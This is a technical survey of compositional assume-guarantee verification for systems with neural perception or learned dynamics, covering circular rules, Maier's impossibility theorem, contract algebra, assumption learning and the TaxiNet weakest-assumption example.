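# Compositional Assume-Guarantee Verification of Modular Learned Dynamics

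## Learned systems built from parts and the problem of checking them

In compositional verification, an engineer checks each part of a large system separately, under stated assumptions about the other parts, and then uses the results to prove that the whole system behaves correctly. Computer scientists first developed this method for digital circuits and conventional software. For roughly a decade, researchers have been trying to extend it to systems in which some parts are neural networks, such as a car that reads traffic lights with a trained classifier or a robot that plans with a trained model of how objects move. These systems are usually too large to verify all at once. Verifying them piece by piece requires knowing when guarantees about individual parts add up to a guarantee about the system.

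### The closed loop

Most of the systems in this literature share a layout, which Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, describe with four parts. A sensor such as a camera takes a reading of the physical state. A perception network turns the reading into an estimate of that state, and a controller turns the estimate into a command. The dynamics, meaning the physics of the vehicle and its surroundings, turn the current state and the command into the next state. Then the cycle repeats. Write s for the state, r for the reading, y for the estimate and u for the command, and one step is

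r ~ ρ(s),  y = p(r),  u = g(y),  s′ = f(s, u).

Here ρ is the sensor, p is the perception network, g is the controller and f is the dynamics. The "~" marks a random draw, since one position can produce many different images. Engineers call this a closed loop because the system's actions change the state it observes next.

One of Watson and colleagues' case studies is an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using TaxiNet, a perception network from Boeing. TaxiNet estimated the aircraft's heading correctly on 91.25% of the images in a bright dataset and 53.87% of those in a dark one. These figures don't give the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline, which is what matters for safety. A single wrong estimate may do no harm if the next one is right, or it may push the aircraft to a position where the network performs worse. *Discovering Closed-Loop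 Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) makes the general point that finding a vision module's failures in isolation does not settle whether the closed loop is safe.

In a second layout, the system also contains a learned dynamics model, or world model, which is a network trained on data to predict the next state from the current state and action. A planner can try out actions on this model before the system takes one. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) attributes the limits of learned world models to the gap between the real dynamics f and the learned approximation. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give a simple calculation of how this gap can weaken a safety guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy that is provably safe for n steps in the model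 is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an ε of one in a thousand and a run of a thousand steps, the bound is about 37%. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) therefore aims for models that predict well and also allow formal analysis, and cites work that learns such models with a measurable error.

### Basic terms

A toy version of the taxiing aircraft is enough to define the terms. The aircraft can be in one of four positions: left of the centreline, on it, right of it, or off the taxiway.

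| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Component | A part of the system with declared inputs and outputs | The controller, which takes an estimated position and returns a steering command |
| Interface | The set of variables through which components are declared to affect one another | The estimated position, which passes from the perception network to the controller |
| Trace | The sequence of states in one run | Left, centre, centre, right |
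| Safety property | A requirement that something bad never happens, so that a finite trace is enough to show a violation | The aircraft never leaves the taxiway |
| Transition system | A set of states and the moves possible between them, without probabilities | From "left" the aircraft can stay, reach the centre or go off |
| Markov chain | A set of states with a probability for each move that depends only on the current state | From "left": centre 0.855, left 0.045, off 0.1 |
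| Markov decision process (MDP) | The same, except that the probabilities also depend on an action chosen at each step | From "left", steering right leads to the centre with probability 0.95 and otherwise changes nothing; steering left leads off |

An MDP becomes a Markov chain once the rule for choosing actions is fixed. In the closed loop, the perception network and the controller together determine that rule. Suppose that when the aircraft is on the left, the network outputs "left" with probability 0.9 and "right" with probability 0.1, and that the controller always steers away from the reported side. The aircraft then steers right with probability 0.9 and reaches the centre with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. It leaves the taxiway with probability 0.1. Watson and colleagues build their models this way, but they use the network's measured error frequencies on real images instead of invented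 ones.

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes a verifier that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property. The verifier answers yes or no to whether the system satisfies the property in that environment, and a "no" normally comes with an error trace, a run that breaks the property. "Safety" has a narrower, technical meaning in "safety property" than in "AI safety". Dalrymple and colleagues, for instance, use "safety" in the broader sense, for any of the most important requirements on a system's behaviour.

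### State explosion

Ten variables that each take ten values have 10¹⁰ joint states, and each additional variable of this kind multiplies that number by ten. This growth is called state explosion. Ten billion states are still manageable for some purposes, since a program that marks each reached state with one bit needs 1.25 gigabytes. But a Markov chain has a probability for every pair of states, so a full table for this system has 10²⁰ entries. Verification tools compress such tables, which helps only to the extent that the table is regular.

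Physical states are mostly continuous, so instead of listing them one by one, verifiers compute sets that are certain to contain every state the system could reach. The work can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) divides the set of starting states into N intervals along each of n axes and analyses the resulting Nⁿ cells, so ten intervals on ten axes would again mean ten billion cells. The overestimate also grows over long runs, because each step starts from the previous step's overestimate.

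Camera inputs make these systems even harder to check. In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) calculate that there are 256 to the power 1,800,000 possible colour images of 1000 by 600 pixels, a number with more than four million digits. Most of these images are noise that no camera would record, and it is hard even to define which ones a proof should cover.

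Splitting the ten-variable system into two halves of five variables gives each half 10⁵ states, for a total of 200,000 instead of ten billion. The halves nearly always affect each other, so the analysis of one half needs some summary of what the other can do to it.

### Four ways to cut a system up

The most familiar way to divide a system is by function, into perception, prediction and control. Păsăreanu and colleagues divide a car's automatic emergency braking this way, with the braking system and the vehicle on one side and the image classifier on the other. The interface is a single variable, the label that the classifier gives to the traffic light. The braking side's local guarantee is that whenever the label is "red", the car's speed falls to zero within three seconds. The classifier's local guarantee is that every image within a fixed distance of a known reference image gets the same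 label as the reference.

A system can also be divided by state variable. A dynamics model for a warehouse robot might contain one small predictor for battery charge and another for position, each using only the few inputs relevant to it. A local guarantee is then a bound on one variable's error, for example that the predicted charge is within 1% of the true charge whenever the predictor's inputs are correct. Factored MDPs, in which each variable depends on only a few others at the previous step, formalize this division.

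The natural places to divide a single network are between its layers. A twenty-layer classifier, for example, can be split after the tenth layer. The first local guarantee is that every image in some set produces internal values inside a certain box, and the second is that every point in the box leads to the label "red". Together they prove the label for the whole set of images. The interface between the two parts is a long list of internal values that usually have no physical meaning, so an engineer has little guidance in choosing the box.

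The last way to divide the problem is by time. Watson and colleagues split a run into phases, each with one environment condition and a fixed number of steps. For example, a run might have fifty steps in bright light and then thirty in the dark. A local guarantee for a phase bounds the probability of reaching an error state during it, given a distribution over starting states. The guarantee must also describe the distribution over states at the end of the phase, because the next phase starts from there.

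An experiment by Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026), reported in *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, shows how much that handover matters. They ran a neural driving controller in a simulator on four kinds of road segment (straight, curve, intersection and roundabout), with 1,000 runs on each. From these runs they estimated how often the car would satisfy a property on longer routes made of several segments, and compared the results with 1,000 simulations of each whole route. The results are statistical estimates, not proofs. For a property that forbids more than three consecutive steps of very slow driving, the two estimates differed by at most 0.054 on all seven routes. The largest error was for a property that requires the car to hold a hard turn of the wheel for three steps at some point, where the composed estimate was too high by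 0.116 on a straight followed by the other three segments in random order. In a whole-route simulation, each segment begins in the state where the last one ended, whereas the separate runs had their own starting states. Pomalapally and colleagues reweight the runs to correct for this, but reweighting works only where the two sets of states overlap.

### Why researchers want composition

Scale is the main reason to check learned systems part by part. Watson and colleagues note that neural network verification works only for networks of modest size. Perception networks can have millions or billions of parameters. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (2026), a research agenda for robots and similar systems, calls end-to-end verification computationally intractable and recommends modular reasoning across perception, planning and control instead.

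That judgement needs some care, because whole-loop methods are improving. On a benchmark in which a camera-driven car must brake in time, the best earlier verifier left 38% of the state space undecided. In 2026, Akinwande and colleagues decided all of it, along with more than 80% of a colour version for which nobody had reported any result. The decided states include those from which their analysis found a failure. They also replaced the camera with a compact network that renders an image from the state (they call this network a world model too), so their guarantee holds for the real car only as far as the rendered images match the camera's. This is progress on one braking task, but a vehicle that must also read signs, predict pedestrians and plan a route is a much larger system to verify.

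Learned components also change often. A company may retrain a perception network every few weeks, and each retraining would invalidate a single proof about the whole system. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) write in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that engineers with a composed proof may not have to re-verify everything if they can show that the new component meets the same contracts and interface obligations as the old one. A contract pairs an assumption about a component's surroundings with a guarantee about its behaviour when the assumption holds. Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that checking components separately also lets engineers use a different verification tool for each, which helps because a discrete controller and a continuous vehicle call for different tools.

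AI safety agendas took up compositional verification early. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proposed AI systems with a "componentized architecture", in which guarantees about components can be combined, according to how the components are connected, into properties of the whole system. In the same year, Seshia and colleagues observed that theories of compositional verification existed for circuits and embedded systems but not yet for AI-based systems. By 2024, the idea was part of the programme that Dalrymple and colleagues call guaranteed safe AI, which requires a quantitative safety guarantee relative to an explicit world model. They describe decomposing the top-level proof obligation into sub-obligations on individual components and applying formal verification to those.

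*Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities from a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, names compositional verification as a route to safety by design, with chains of verification from the hardware upward. The next edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), keeps the item and states that current methods of quantitative verification are not common or practical for frontier AI systems. The worked examples are indeed mostly vehicles and aircraft.

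### When local guarantees add up

In the braking car example, one component provably stops the car within three seconds of a "red" label, and the other provably gives the right label to every image close enough to a reference image. The car may still fail to stop at a red light, because heavy rain can produce an image that is not close to any reference image, and then neither guarantee applies. So the first condition is that the guarantees cover every case that the neighbouring components can produce, which requires a precise statement of what each component must do. Often no such statement exists. For example, nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what a correct pedestrian detector computes. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the resulting task as compositional verification without compositional specifications, and point to techniques that infer the contracts between components automatically.

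The loop between perception and control can make a safety argument circular. Suppose the perception network is accurate as long as the car stays in its lane, and the controller keeps the car in its lane as long as the perception network is accurate. Both statements can be true even if the car leaves its lane, because each assumes what the other is meant to establish. A sound proof has to break the circle, for instance by arguing forward one step at a time from a safe starting position. The rules for doing so are the core of assume-guarantee reasoning.

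Components can also affect each other in ways that no interface lists, which is called entanglement. Hard braking tips the front of a car downward, which tilts the camera and changes the images that the classifier receives just when its label matters most. If the engineers checked the classifier only on images from a level camera, the conclusion about the car can be false even though both local proofs are correct.

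## Assume-guarantee rules and contracts

An assume-guarantee rule derives a property of the whole system from properties of its components, each checked separately under assumptions. Flanagan, Freund and Qadeer (2001), in *Thread-Modular Verification For Shared-Memory Programs*, credit the method to work from the early 1980s by Misra and Chandy and by Jones. Misra and Chandy wrote about processes that exchange messages, while Jones wrote about programs that share memory. Jones asked the programmer to specify how much interference each program can tolerate from the others and how much it may cause.

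### The basic rule

The simplest rule concerns two components, M1 and M2, and a property P that the whole system should have. If M1 satisfies P under an assumption A, and M2 satisfies A, then M1 and M2 together satisfy P. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, write the claim that M satisfies P under A as a triple, ⟨A, M, P⟩. The triple is true if every system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies P. With "∥" for components running together and "true" for an empty assumption, the rule is

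⟨A, M1, P⟩ and ⟨true, M2, A⟩ ⟹ ⟨true, M1 ∥ M2, P⟩.

The rule holds because both M1 and M2 must allow any run of the combined system. Every run that M2 allows satisfies A, and every run that M1 allows and that satisfies A also satisfies P, so every run of the combined system satisfies P. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* (Namjoshi and Trefler, 2010) extends the argument to a chain of any length, in which each component's guarantee is the next one's assumption.

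For example, suppose a car approaches a red light from far away at no more than 10 metres per second. M1 is the controller and the vehicle. It brakes at 5 metres per second squared whenever the label is "red", so it needs at most 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. M2 is the camera and the classifier. P is the property that the car never crosses the stop line while the light is red. A is the condition that the label is "red" whenever the car is within 15 metres of the line. Under A, the car starts braking at least 15 metres from the line and stops at least 5 metres short of it, so M1 satisfies P. If the engineers have also shown that the classifier outputs "red" everywhere within 20 metres of a red light, then M2 satisfies A, and the rule implies that the car satisfies P.

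Any distance from 10 to 20 metres would have worked as well as 15. With 5 metres, M1 could cross the line even though A held, and with 30 metres nobody could show that M2 satisfies A. So A has to be strong enough to keep M1 from crossing the line and weak enough that M2 can be shown to satisfy it. The least restrictive such A is called the weakest assumption, and an algorithm can compute it from M1 and P without a model of M2.

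In principle the rule can prove every true property, as Namjoshi and Trefler show, because A can be a complete description of M2. But then checking M1 under A is the same as checking the whole system. The rule saves work only if someone finds an A that is much simpler than M2. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998), in *You assume, we guarantee*, encountered this difficulty when they tried the method on large verification problems, and reported that success depended critically on building suitable abstractions.

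Components that contradict each other can also make properties hold vacuously. Suppose M1 always changes a shared variable from 0 to 1 at the next step, and M2 always keeps it at 0. When the variable is 0, the two cannot take a joint step. They then have no infinite joint runs, so every property is true of all such runs. Namjoshi and Trefler therefore consider only combinations that can always take another step.

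### Circular reasoning

In the braking example, the classifier needs nothing from the controller. In the earlier lane-keeping example, the perception network and the controller each rely on the other's guarantee. A tempting rule for such a pair is

⟨P2, M1, P1⟩ and ⟨P1, M2, P2⟩ ⟹ ⟨true, M1 ∥ M2, P1 and P2⟩.

This rule is unsound, meaning that it can "prove" false statements. Two one-line components show why:

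- M1: at every step, x = y.
- M2: at every step, y = x.

Let P1 be "x is always 0" and P2 be "y is always 0". M1 satisfies P1 if P2 holds, and M2 satisfies P2 if P1 holds, so both premises are true. But the combined system can also run with x = y = 1 at every step, which violates both properties.

Adding a delay fixes the example. Suppose both variables start at 0, M1 sets x at step t+1 to the value of y at step t, and M2 sets y at step t+1 to the value of x at step t. Then both variables do stay at 0 forever.

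Namjoshi and Trefler state the general form of the repair, in which P1 and P2 are conditions on a single step. M1 must guarantee that P1 holds at each step provided that P2 held at all earlier steps, and M2 must guarantee the same with P1 and P2 exchanged. It follows by induction that both conditions hold at every step. They hold at step 0 because there are no earlier steps, and if they hold at every step before a given one, the local guarantees make them hold at that step too. Misra and Chandy's rule for message-passing processes already had such a delay between assumption and guarantee. Abadi and Lamport later built it into a general theory of specifications, in which a component must keep its guarantee for at least one step longer than its environment keeps the assumption.

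The argument depends on there being a first step at which a property fails, and only safety properties always have one. For example, two drivers at a narrow bridge might each plan to cross as soon as the other has crossed. Each driver eventually crosses if the other does, but both may wait forever, and there is no step at which "eventually crosses" first fails.

The closed loop of perception and control contains a delay, because the network estimates the car's position from the current image and the resulting command affects only the next position. If the car is in its lane at step t, the estimate is accurate at step t, and if the estimate is accurate at step t, the car is in its lane at step t+1. One delay anywhere in the loop is enough for the induction, provided the car starts in its lane. Continuous time has no next step, so this induction does not apply, and contracts for continuous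 feedback have to avoid circular reasoning in another way.

The delayed rule is sound, but it can fail to prove true properties. Suppose the controller keeps the car in its lane only if the position error stays below 20 centimetres, while the stated property of the network is an error below 50 centimetres. The premise about the controller is then false, even if the network's error never exceeds 10 centimetres. The proof needs a helper assertion, here the 20-centimetre bound, which must be proved along with the rest. Namjoshi and Trefler build helper assertions into the circular rule and show that the resulting rule is sound and can prove every true property, given the right helpers. The helpers need to mention only interface variables. Namjoshi and Trefler also show how to turn a circular proof into a non-circular one and back, so circular rules don't make more properties provable. Engineers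 like circular rules because they match how components respond to each other.

### Maier's theorem

Many researchers have repaired the tempting rule by adding a side condition, such as the delay, that rules out the bad cases. In 2003, Maier's *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* proved that no compositional rule repaired this way can be both sound and complete.

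Maier treats components and properties as elements of one ordered set. The expression x ≤ y means that x satisfies y, or refines it. Any two elements have a greatest lower bound, x ∧ y, which stands for two components running together or for two properties holding at once. A greatest element, 1, allows everything. In this notation the tempting rule has the premises P2 ∧ M1 ≤ P1 and P1 ∧ M2 ≤ P2 and the conclusion M1 ∧ M2 ≤ P1 ∧ P2. It fails when both components are 1 and both properties are the same element other than 1. The theorem depends on how Maier defines the other terms:

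| Term | Maier's definition |
|---|---|
| Assume-guarantee rule | Premises, a conclusion and a side condition, where nothing on the left of the conclusion appears on the right of a premise |
| Circular | The premises alone, without the side condition, do not imply the conclusion |
| Sound | Whenever the premises and the side condition are true, the conclusion is true |
| Complete | Whenever the premises and the conclusion are true, the side condition is true |
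| Compositional | No premise contains M1 ∧ M2, and the side condition is a logical combination of conditions that each involve at most one of the two components |

No circular assume-guarantee rule can be sound, complete and compositional if the ordered set contains "forks" of every finite width. A fork of width n has a lowest element x₀ and n further elements, any two of which have x₀ as their greatest lower bound. This requirement is mild, since sets of possible behaviours, ordered by inclusion, contain infinitely wide forks whenever there are at least two different events. Maier shows this for both safety properties and temporal properties in general.

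The proof is a counting argument. For the tempting rule, set P1 and P2 to x₀, so the premises are true for any components. If M1 and M2 are different elements of the fork, their combination is x₀ and the conclusion is true, so a complete rule must apply. If M1 and M2 are the same element, other than x₀, their combination is that element and the conclusion is false, so a sound rule must not apply. The side condition therefore has to detect whether the two components are equal. A compositional side condition contains a fixed number r of yes-or-no conditions about M1, which can distinguish at most 2^r elements. A fork of width 2^r has 2^r + 1 elements, so at least two of them give identical answers, and the side condition cannot be right about both.

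A circular rule can easily have any two of soundness, completeness, and a side condition that can be checked one component at a time. Using the conclusion as the side condition makes the rule trivially sound and complete, but checking it means checking the whole system. Conditions that can be checked one component at a time, such as the delay, give sound rules that sometimes don't apply even though the conclusion is true. So when a circular proof attempt fails, the system isn't necessarily faulty. This doesn't contradict Namjoshi and Trefler, because they define completeness differently from Maier. They call a rule complete if every true conclusion can be proved with some choice of helper assertions, while Maier requires the rule to apply to the properties already chosen, without new helpers.

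### Contracts as pairs

A contract is a pair C = (A, G) of an assumption and a guarantee. A component implements C if it satisfies "A implies G", so it may do anything once the assumption fails. An environment is valid for C if it satisfies A. Benveniste and colleagues set out an early version of contract theory in the 2000s, and Incer and colleagues later developed its algebra. *The Algebra of Contracts* (Incer Romeo, 2022) motivates the theory with the difficulty companies have in combining subsystems from many manufacturers.

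*Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) lists the main operations on two contracts, C = (A, G) and C′ = (A′, G′). In the formulas, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

| Operation | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement, C ≤ C′ | C can replace C′, because it assumes no more and guarantees no less | A′ ⇒ A, and (G ∨ ¬A) ⇒ (G′ ∨ ¬A′) |
| Composition, C ∥ C′ | The contract of the two components connected together | Assumption: (A ∧ A′) ∨ (A ∧ ¬G) ∨ (A′ ∧ ¬G′). Guarantee: (G ∨ ¬A) ∧ (G′ ∨ ¬A′) |
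| Quotient, C / C′ | The least demanding contract for a missing component that, connected to C′, gives a refinement of C | Assumption: A ∧ (¬A′ ∨ G′). Guarantee: (A′ ∧ G) ∨ ¬A ∨ (A′ ∧ ¬G′) |
| Merging, C • C′ | Two sets of requirements on the same component | Assumption: A ∧ A′. Guarantee: (G ∧ G′) ∨ ¬A ∨ ¬A′ |

The first term of a composition's assumption, A ∧ A′, requires the environment to satisfy both components' assumptions. The other two terms describe runs in which a component breaks its own contract. Correct components never produce such runs, so nothing is required of the environment in them. One component's guarantee can therefore discharge another's assumption. In the braking example, M1 has the contract (A, P), where A is "red within 15 metres", and M2 has the contract (true, B), where B is "red within 20 metres". The composed assumption simplifies to A ∨ ¬B, which is always true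 because B implies A, so nothing further is required of the car's environment. The composed guarantee, (P ∨ ¬A) ∧ B, implies P. The basic rule is therefore a special case of composition.

Refinement matters most when a component changes. If engineers retrain the classifier and show that it now outputs "red" within 25 metres, the new contract refines the old one. Replacing a contract with its refinement always refines the composition, so the proof about the car still holds. These formulas all treat a guarantee as either true or false of a run, so guarantees that hold with some probability need different operators.

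The composed formulas still mention internal variables, such as the label, that a user of the whole system does not see or need. Pacti, an open-source tool by Incer and colleagues, computes compositions and quotients and removes these variables. Suppose a sensor guarantees an estimate y within 1 metre of the true distance d, and a controller assumes y ≥ 5 and guarantees a speed u ≤ y/5. Pacti eliminates y from the assumption by finding a condition on d that makes y ≥ 5 true for every possible estimate, which is d ≥ 6. It eliminates y from the guarantee by finding a consequence that holds for every possible estimate, which is u ≤ (d + 1)/5. Elimination can only strengthen assumptions and weaken guarantees, so the result is safe to rely on. The original tool handles propositional logic and linear arithmetic but does not model time.

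Many published guarantees lack an assumption precise enough to go into such a tool. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime checks for computer-controlled physical systems. Most of the formalized assumptions appear in assume-guarantee work. Assumptions about sensing and perception were often vague, and those about neural components were rarely explicit.

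### Learning assumptions automatically

For a long time, people had to invent the assumptions by hand. In 2003, Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu showed how to find them automatically with L\*, Angluin's 1987 algorithm for reconstructing an unknown finite automaton. Such an automaton accepts some sequences of events and rejects others. L\* builds a candidate automaton from answers to queries about whether the unknown automaton accepts particular sequences. When the candidate is wrong, L\* needs a sequence on which the two automata differ.

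In the assume-guarantee version, the unknown automaton is the weakest assumption, and a model checker, a program that searches all states of a finite model, answers the questions. The loop, which Bobaru, Păsăreanu and Giannakopoulou describe in *Automated Assume-Guarantee Reasoning by Abstraction Refinement*, runs as follows:

1. L\* picks sequences of interface events. For each one, the model checker determines whether M1 can break P when its surroundings produce that sequence. L\* builds a candidate assumption A from the answers.
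2. The model checker tests ⟨A, M1, P⟩. If this fails, A is too weak, because it allows a sequence on which M1 breaks P. L\* uses that sequence to correct A and the loop starts again.
3. The model checker tests ⟨true, M2, A⟩. If this succeeds, the basic rule proves P and the loop ends.
4. If it fails, M2 can produce a sequence that A forbids. The model checker runs M1 on that sequence. If P fails, the system has a real fault and the sequence demonstrates it. If P holds, A is too strong, and L\* uses the sequence to correct it.

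For the braking car, with distances in five-metre blocks, a first candidate might allow any labels. Step 2 rejects it because the car crosses the line if the label is "green" all the way. A second candidate might require "red" at every distance. M1 is then safe, but the classifier outputs "green" at 40 metres, where the light is only a few pixels wide. Step 4 shows that this output is harmless, and a later candidate that requires "red" within 15 metres passes both tests. The loop always ends, because each new candidate has more states than the last and none has more than the smallest automaton for the weakest assumption. It often ends well before reaching that size, since any assumption that passes both tests is sufficient.

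*Learning to divide and conquer* (Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2008) describes five years of work on a fully automated framework of this kind. Instead of using L\*, Bobaru and colleagues start with a coarse simplification of one component as the assumption and add detail wherever a counterexample turns out to be spurious. Both approaches require model-checking M2, which is realistic for a communication protocol but not for a camera that feeds a large neural network.

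### How much decomposition saves

Generating assumptions automatically made it possible to test whether decomposition helps. In *Breaking up is hard to do*, Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008) compared assume-guarantee reasoning with verification of the whole system on a set of systems and properties, using two verifiers, FLAVERS and LTSA. They tried every way of dividing each system into two parts and made the systems larger by adding more repeated tasks. Assume-guarantee reasoning could handle larger systems in only a few cases, and those systems were only a few sizes larger. Cobleigh and colleagues called the results discouraging.

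The study tried every two-way division, so bad luck in choosing where to cut can't explain the result. Decomposition can add more work than it saves for other reasons. A component checked alone may reach many states that its neighbours would have ruled out, and each L\* query requires another run of the model checker. The learned assumption can also turn out nearly as large as the component it stands for. The study leaves open whether divisions into three or more parts would do better. Its comparison also presupposes that the whole system can be verified at once, which is usually not feasible for a vehicle with a large perception network.

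Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, study distributed protocols that must work for any number of participants. A model checker can't check every case because there are infinitely many. The usual proof uses an inductive invariant, a formula that is true at the start, stays true after every possible step, and implies the safety property. These formulas tend to be large because they must stay true after every step of the entire system. Dardik and Kang find a local invariant for each component, which only has to stay true after that component's steps while its assumption holds. The local invariants joined by "and" form an invariant for the whole system.

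Endive, an existing search tool, took 34.82 seconds to find an invariant for the whole of two-phase commit, a standard protocol by which several databases agree to accept or cancel a transaction. It took 15.44, 30.43 and 6.13 seconds for the three components, which is slightly faster if the searches run in parallel but slower if they run one after another, for a total of 52 seconds. The harder test was a protocol that MongoDB, a database company, uses to keep copies of data consistent. Endive failed on the whole protocol but found an invariant for one of its three components in 19.80 seconds. Dardik and Kang wrote the invariants for the other two by hand. They also had to construct the machine-checked proof for the whole system by hand. That proof took 1,686 steps, while the three local proofs took 61, 123 and 188, so the clearest improvement was in proof length. Dardik and Kang also chose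 the divisions and wrote all the linking assumptions themselves. L\* can find such assumptions automatically, but only for finite systems and only once somebody has chosen the division.

Narter and colleagues extend Pacti to temporal contracts, written in a format called GR(1) that specifies what holds at the start, what always holds, and what happens again and again. Earlier tools for temporal contracts could check a designer's refinement, but could not compute the contract for a set of connected components or for a missing one. Their example is an emergency braking system with a supervisor that issues speed commands, a vehicle that follows them to within 0.5 metres per second, and a predictor of the remaining distance to an obstacle. The supervisor treats an obstacle within 10 metres as urgent and one between 10 and 15 metres as a warning.

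The composed contract requires the obstacle to be at least 20 metres away whenever the supervisor's inputs report a clear road, a requirement that neither the supervisor's contract nor the vehicle's contained. When the road is reported clear, the supervisor may command a speed in metres per second as low as a tenth of the distance in metres, but the vehicle assumes that any command to keep moving is at least 2 metres per second. At 18 metres, a command of 1.8 metres per second would satisfy the supervisor's contract but break the vehicle's assumption. Pacti also computed a quotient, the contract that any replacement supervisor would have to meet. It requires, among other things, that the commanded speed in metres per second never exceed the distance in metres minus 1.5. Computing the composition and the quotient took a median of 0.93 seconds.

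The method scales unevenly. On one family of artificial problems with true-or-false variables, eliminating variables from assumptions took 0.06 seconds with two variables, 27 seconds with six, and more than ten minutes with eight. With linear arithmetic, it took less than 0.8 seconds with up to eight variables. The results are also approximate, because an exact answer may not fit the GR(1) format. Narter and colleagues found no unsound results in 16,000 random checks, but on the non-trivial problems, the computed formula was exact in only 35.3% of cases for strengthening eliminations and 78.6% for weakening ones. The tool may therefore produce a stricter assumption than the system needs.

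In the braking example, the predictor's contract requires the predicted distance to exactly equal the current distance minus one second of travel. On a clear road, the composed contract then guarantees a predicted distance of at least 4d/5 − 0.5 metres, where d is the current distance. A learned predictor that could be wrong by up to η metres would lower this bound by η, but the contract algebra does not determine the value of η.

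## Deriving what a perception network must satisfy

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu and colleagues analyse only the controller and the dynamics, which avoids model-checking the camera and the perception network. They compute the weakest assumption on the network's outputs that keeps the system safe. Any perception network used in the system must satisfy this assumption, whatever its size or training data.

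In their 2018 emergency-braking proposal, Păsăreanu and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting from regions of images that the network provably labels alike. This left open how those regions relate to the vehicle's safety. Starting from the safety property answers that question, because the property determines which outputs matter.

### The taxiing aircraft

The worked example is the taxiing aircraft steered with TaxiNet. This 24-layer network takes a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres and its heading relative to the centreline in degrees. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) reports average errors of 1.185 metres and 7.86 degrees on 11,108 test images. The aircraft is safe as long as it stays within 8 metres of the centreline and its heading stays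 within 35 degrees of the centreline's direction.

To get a finite model, Păsăreanu and colleagues divide the distance into left, centre (within 2.7 metres of the line) and right. They divide the heading into left, roughly straight (within about 11.7 degrees) and right. This gives nine possible states and nine possible estimates. The controller reads the estimate and commands a left turn, a right turn or no turn.

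Every run starts with the aircraft on the centreline, pointing straight, and simple rules give each next state. If the aircraft turns right from the start, for example, its next state is right of the line, pointing right. Another right turn would then break the heading limit and going straight would take it off the taxiway, so only a left turn is safe.

Păsăreanu and colleagues first check the model with perfect perception, where every estimate equals the true state. This check would expose controller faults unrelated to the network, and it finds none. They then allow any estimate in any state. The aircraft can now leave the taxiway, and the task is to find exactly which estimates cause this.

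### Computing the weakest assumption

In the notation of the basic rule, M1 is the controller and the dynamics, M2 is the camera and the network, and P is the safety property. The interface consists of the true states, which the camera observes, and the estimates. The algorithm adapts one for software components that Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer published in *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification* in 2002. It has six steps:

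1. Combine M1 with an error automaton for P, which follows each run and enters a special error state as soon as the run breaks P.
2. Hide all actions outside the interface, such as the steering commands.
3. Propagate errors backwards. If a hidden action or an update of the true state can lead from some state to the error state, that state becomes an error as well.
4. Make the automaton deterministic. One visible sequence may lead to several states, so the algorithm tracks the whole set of them, and treats the set as an error if any member is one.
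5. Complete the automaton. Any visible action without a transition now leads to a "sink" state that permits everything afterwards. M1 never produces these sequences, so there is no reason to forbid them.
6. Remove the error state and every transition into it. What remains is the assumption.

Suppose the aircraft is right of the line and pointing right, and the network reports "centre, straight". The controller commands the aircraft to go straight, and it leaves the taxiway. Step 1 records the error, and step 2 hides the command that led to it. Step 3 moves the error back to the moment just after the estimate. Step 6 deletes "centre, straight" from the estimates the assumption permits in this state.

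The 2002 algorithm propagated errors only over hidden actions. Păsăreanu and colleagues also propagate them over updates of the true state, because the dynamics produce those updates and the perception side only reads them. Without this change, the assumption could permit a fatal estimate and then forbid the update "the aircraft is now off the taxiway". No network could satisfy that assumption, because a network can't stop the aircraft's position from changing. With the change, every forbidden sequence ends with an estimate, which the network controls.

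Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that the result is the weakest assumption: M2 satisfies it if and only if M1 and M2 together satisfy P. The proof uses the fact that true states and estimates alternate. The "if" half is useful in practice because it means that when a network violates the weakest assumption, the modelled system can break P. With a hand-written assumption, a network that fails the second premise might still be safe, because the assumption may be stricter than necessary.

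### Which mistakes the network may make

A second algorithm turns the assumption into separate rules for single images. It looks for states of the automaton in which some estimate leads to an error, and collects the estimates that don't. It then writes a rule of the form "if the true state is this, the estimate must be one of these". One such rule for TaxiNet reads, in words:

If the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 metres to the right of the centreline and points between 11.66 and 35 degrees to the right, the network must output "centre, pointing right", "right, straight" or "right, pointing right".

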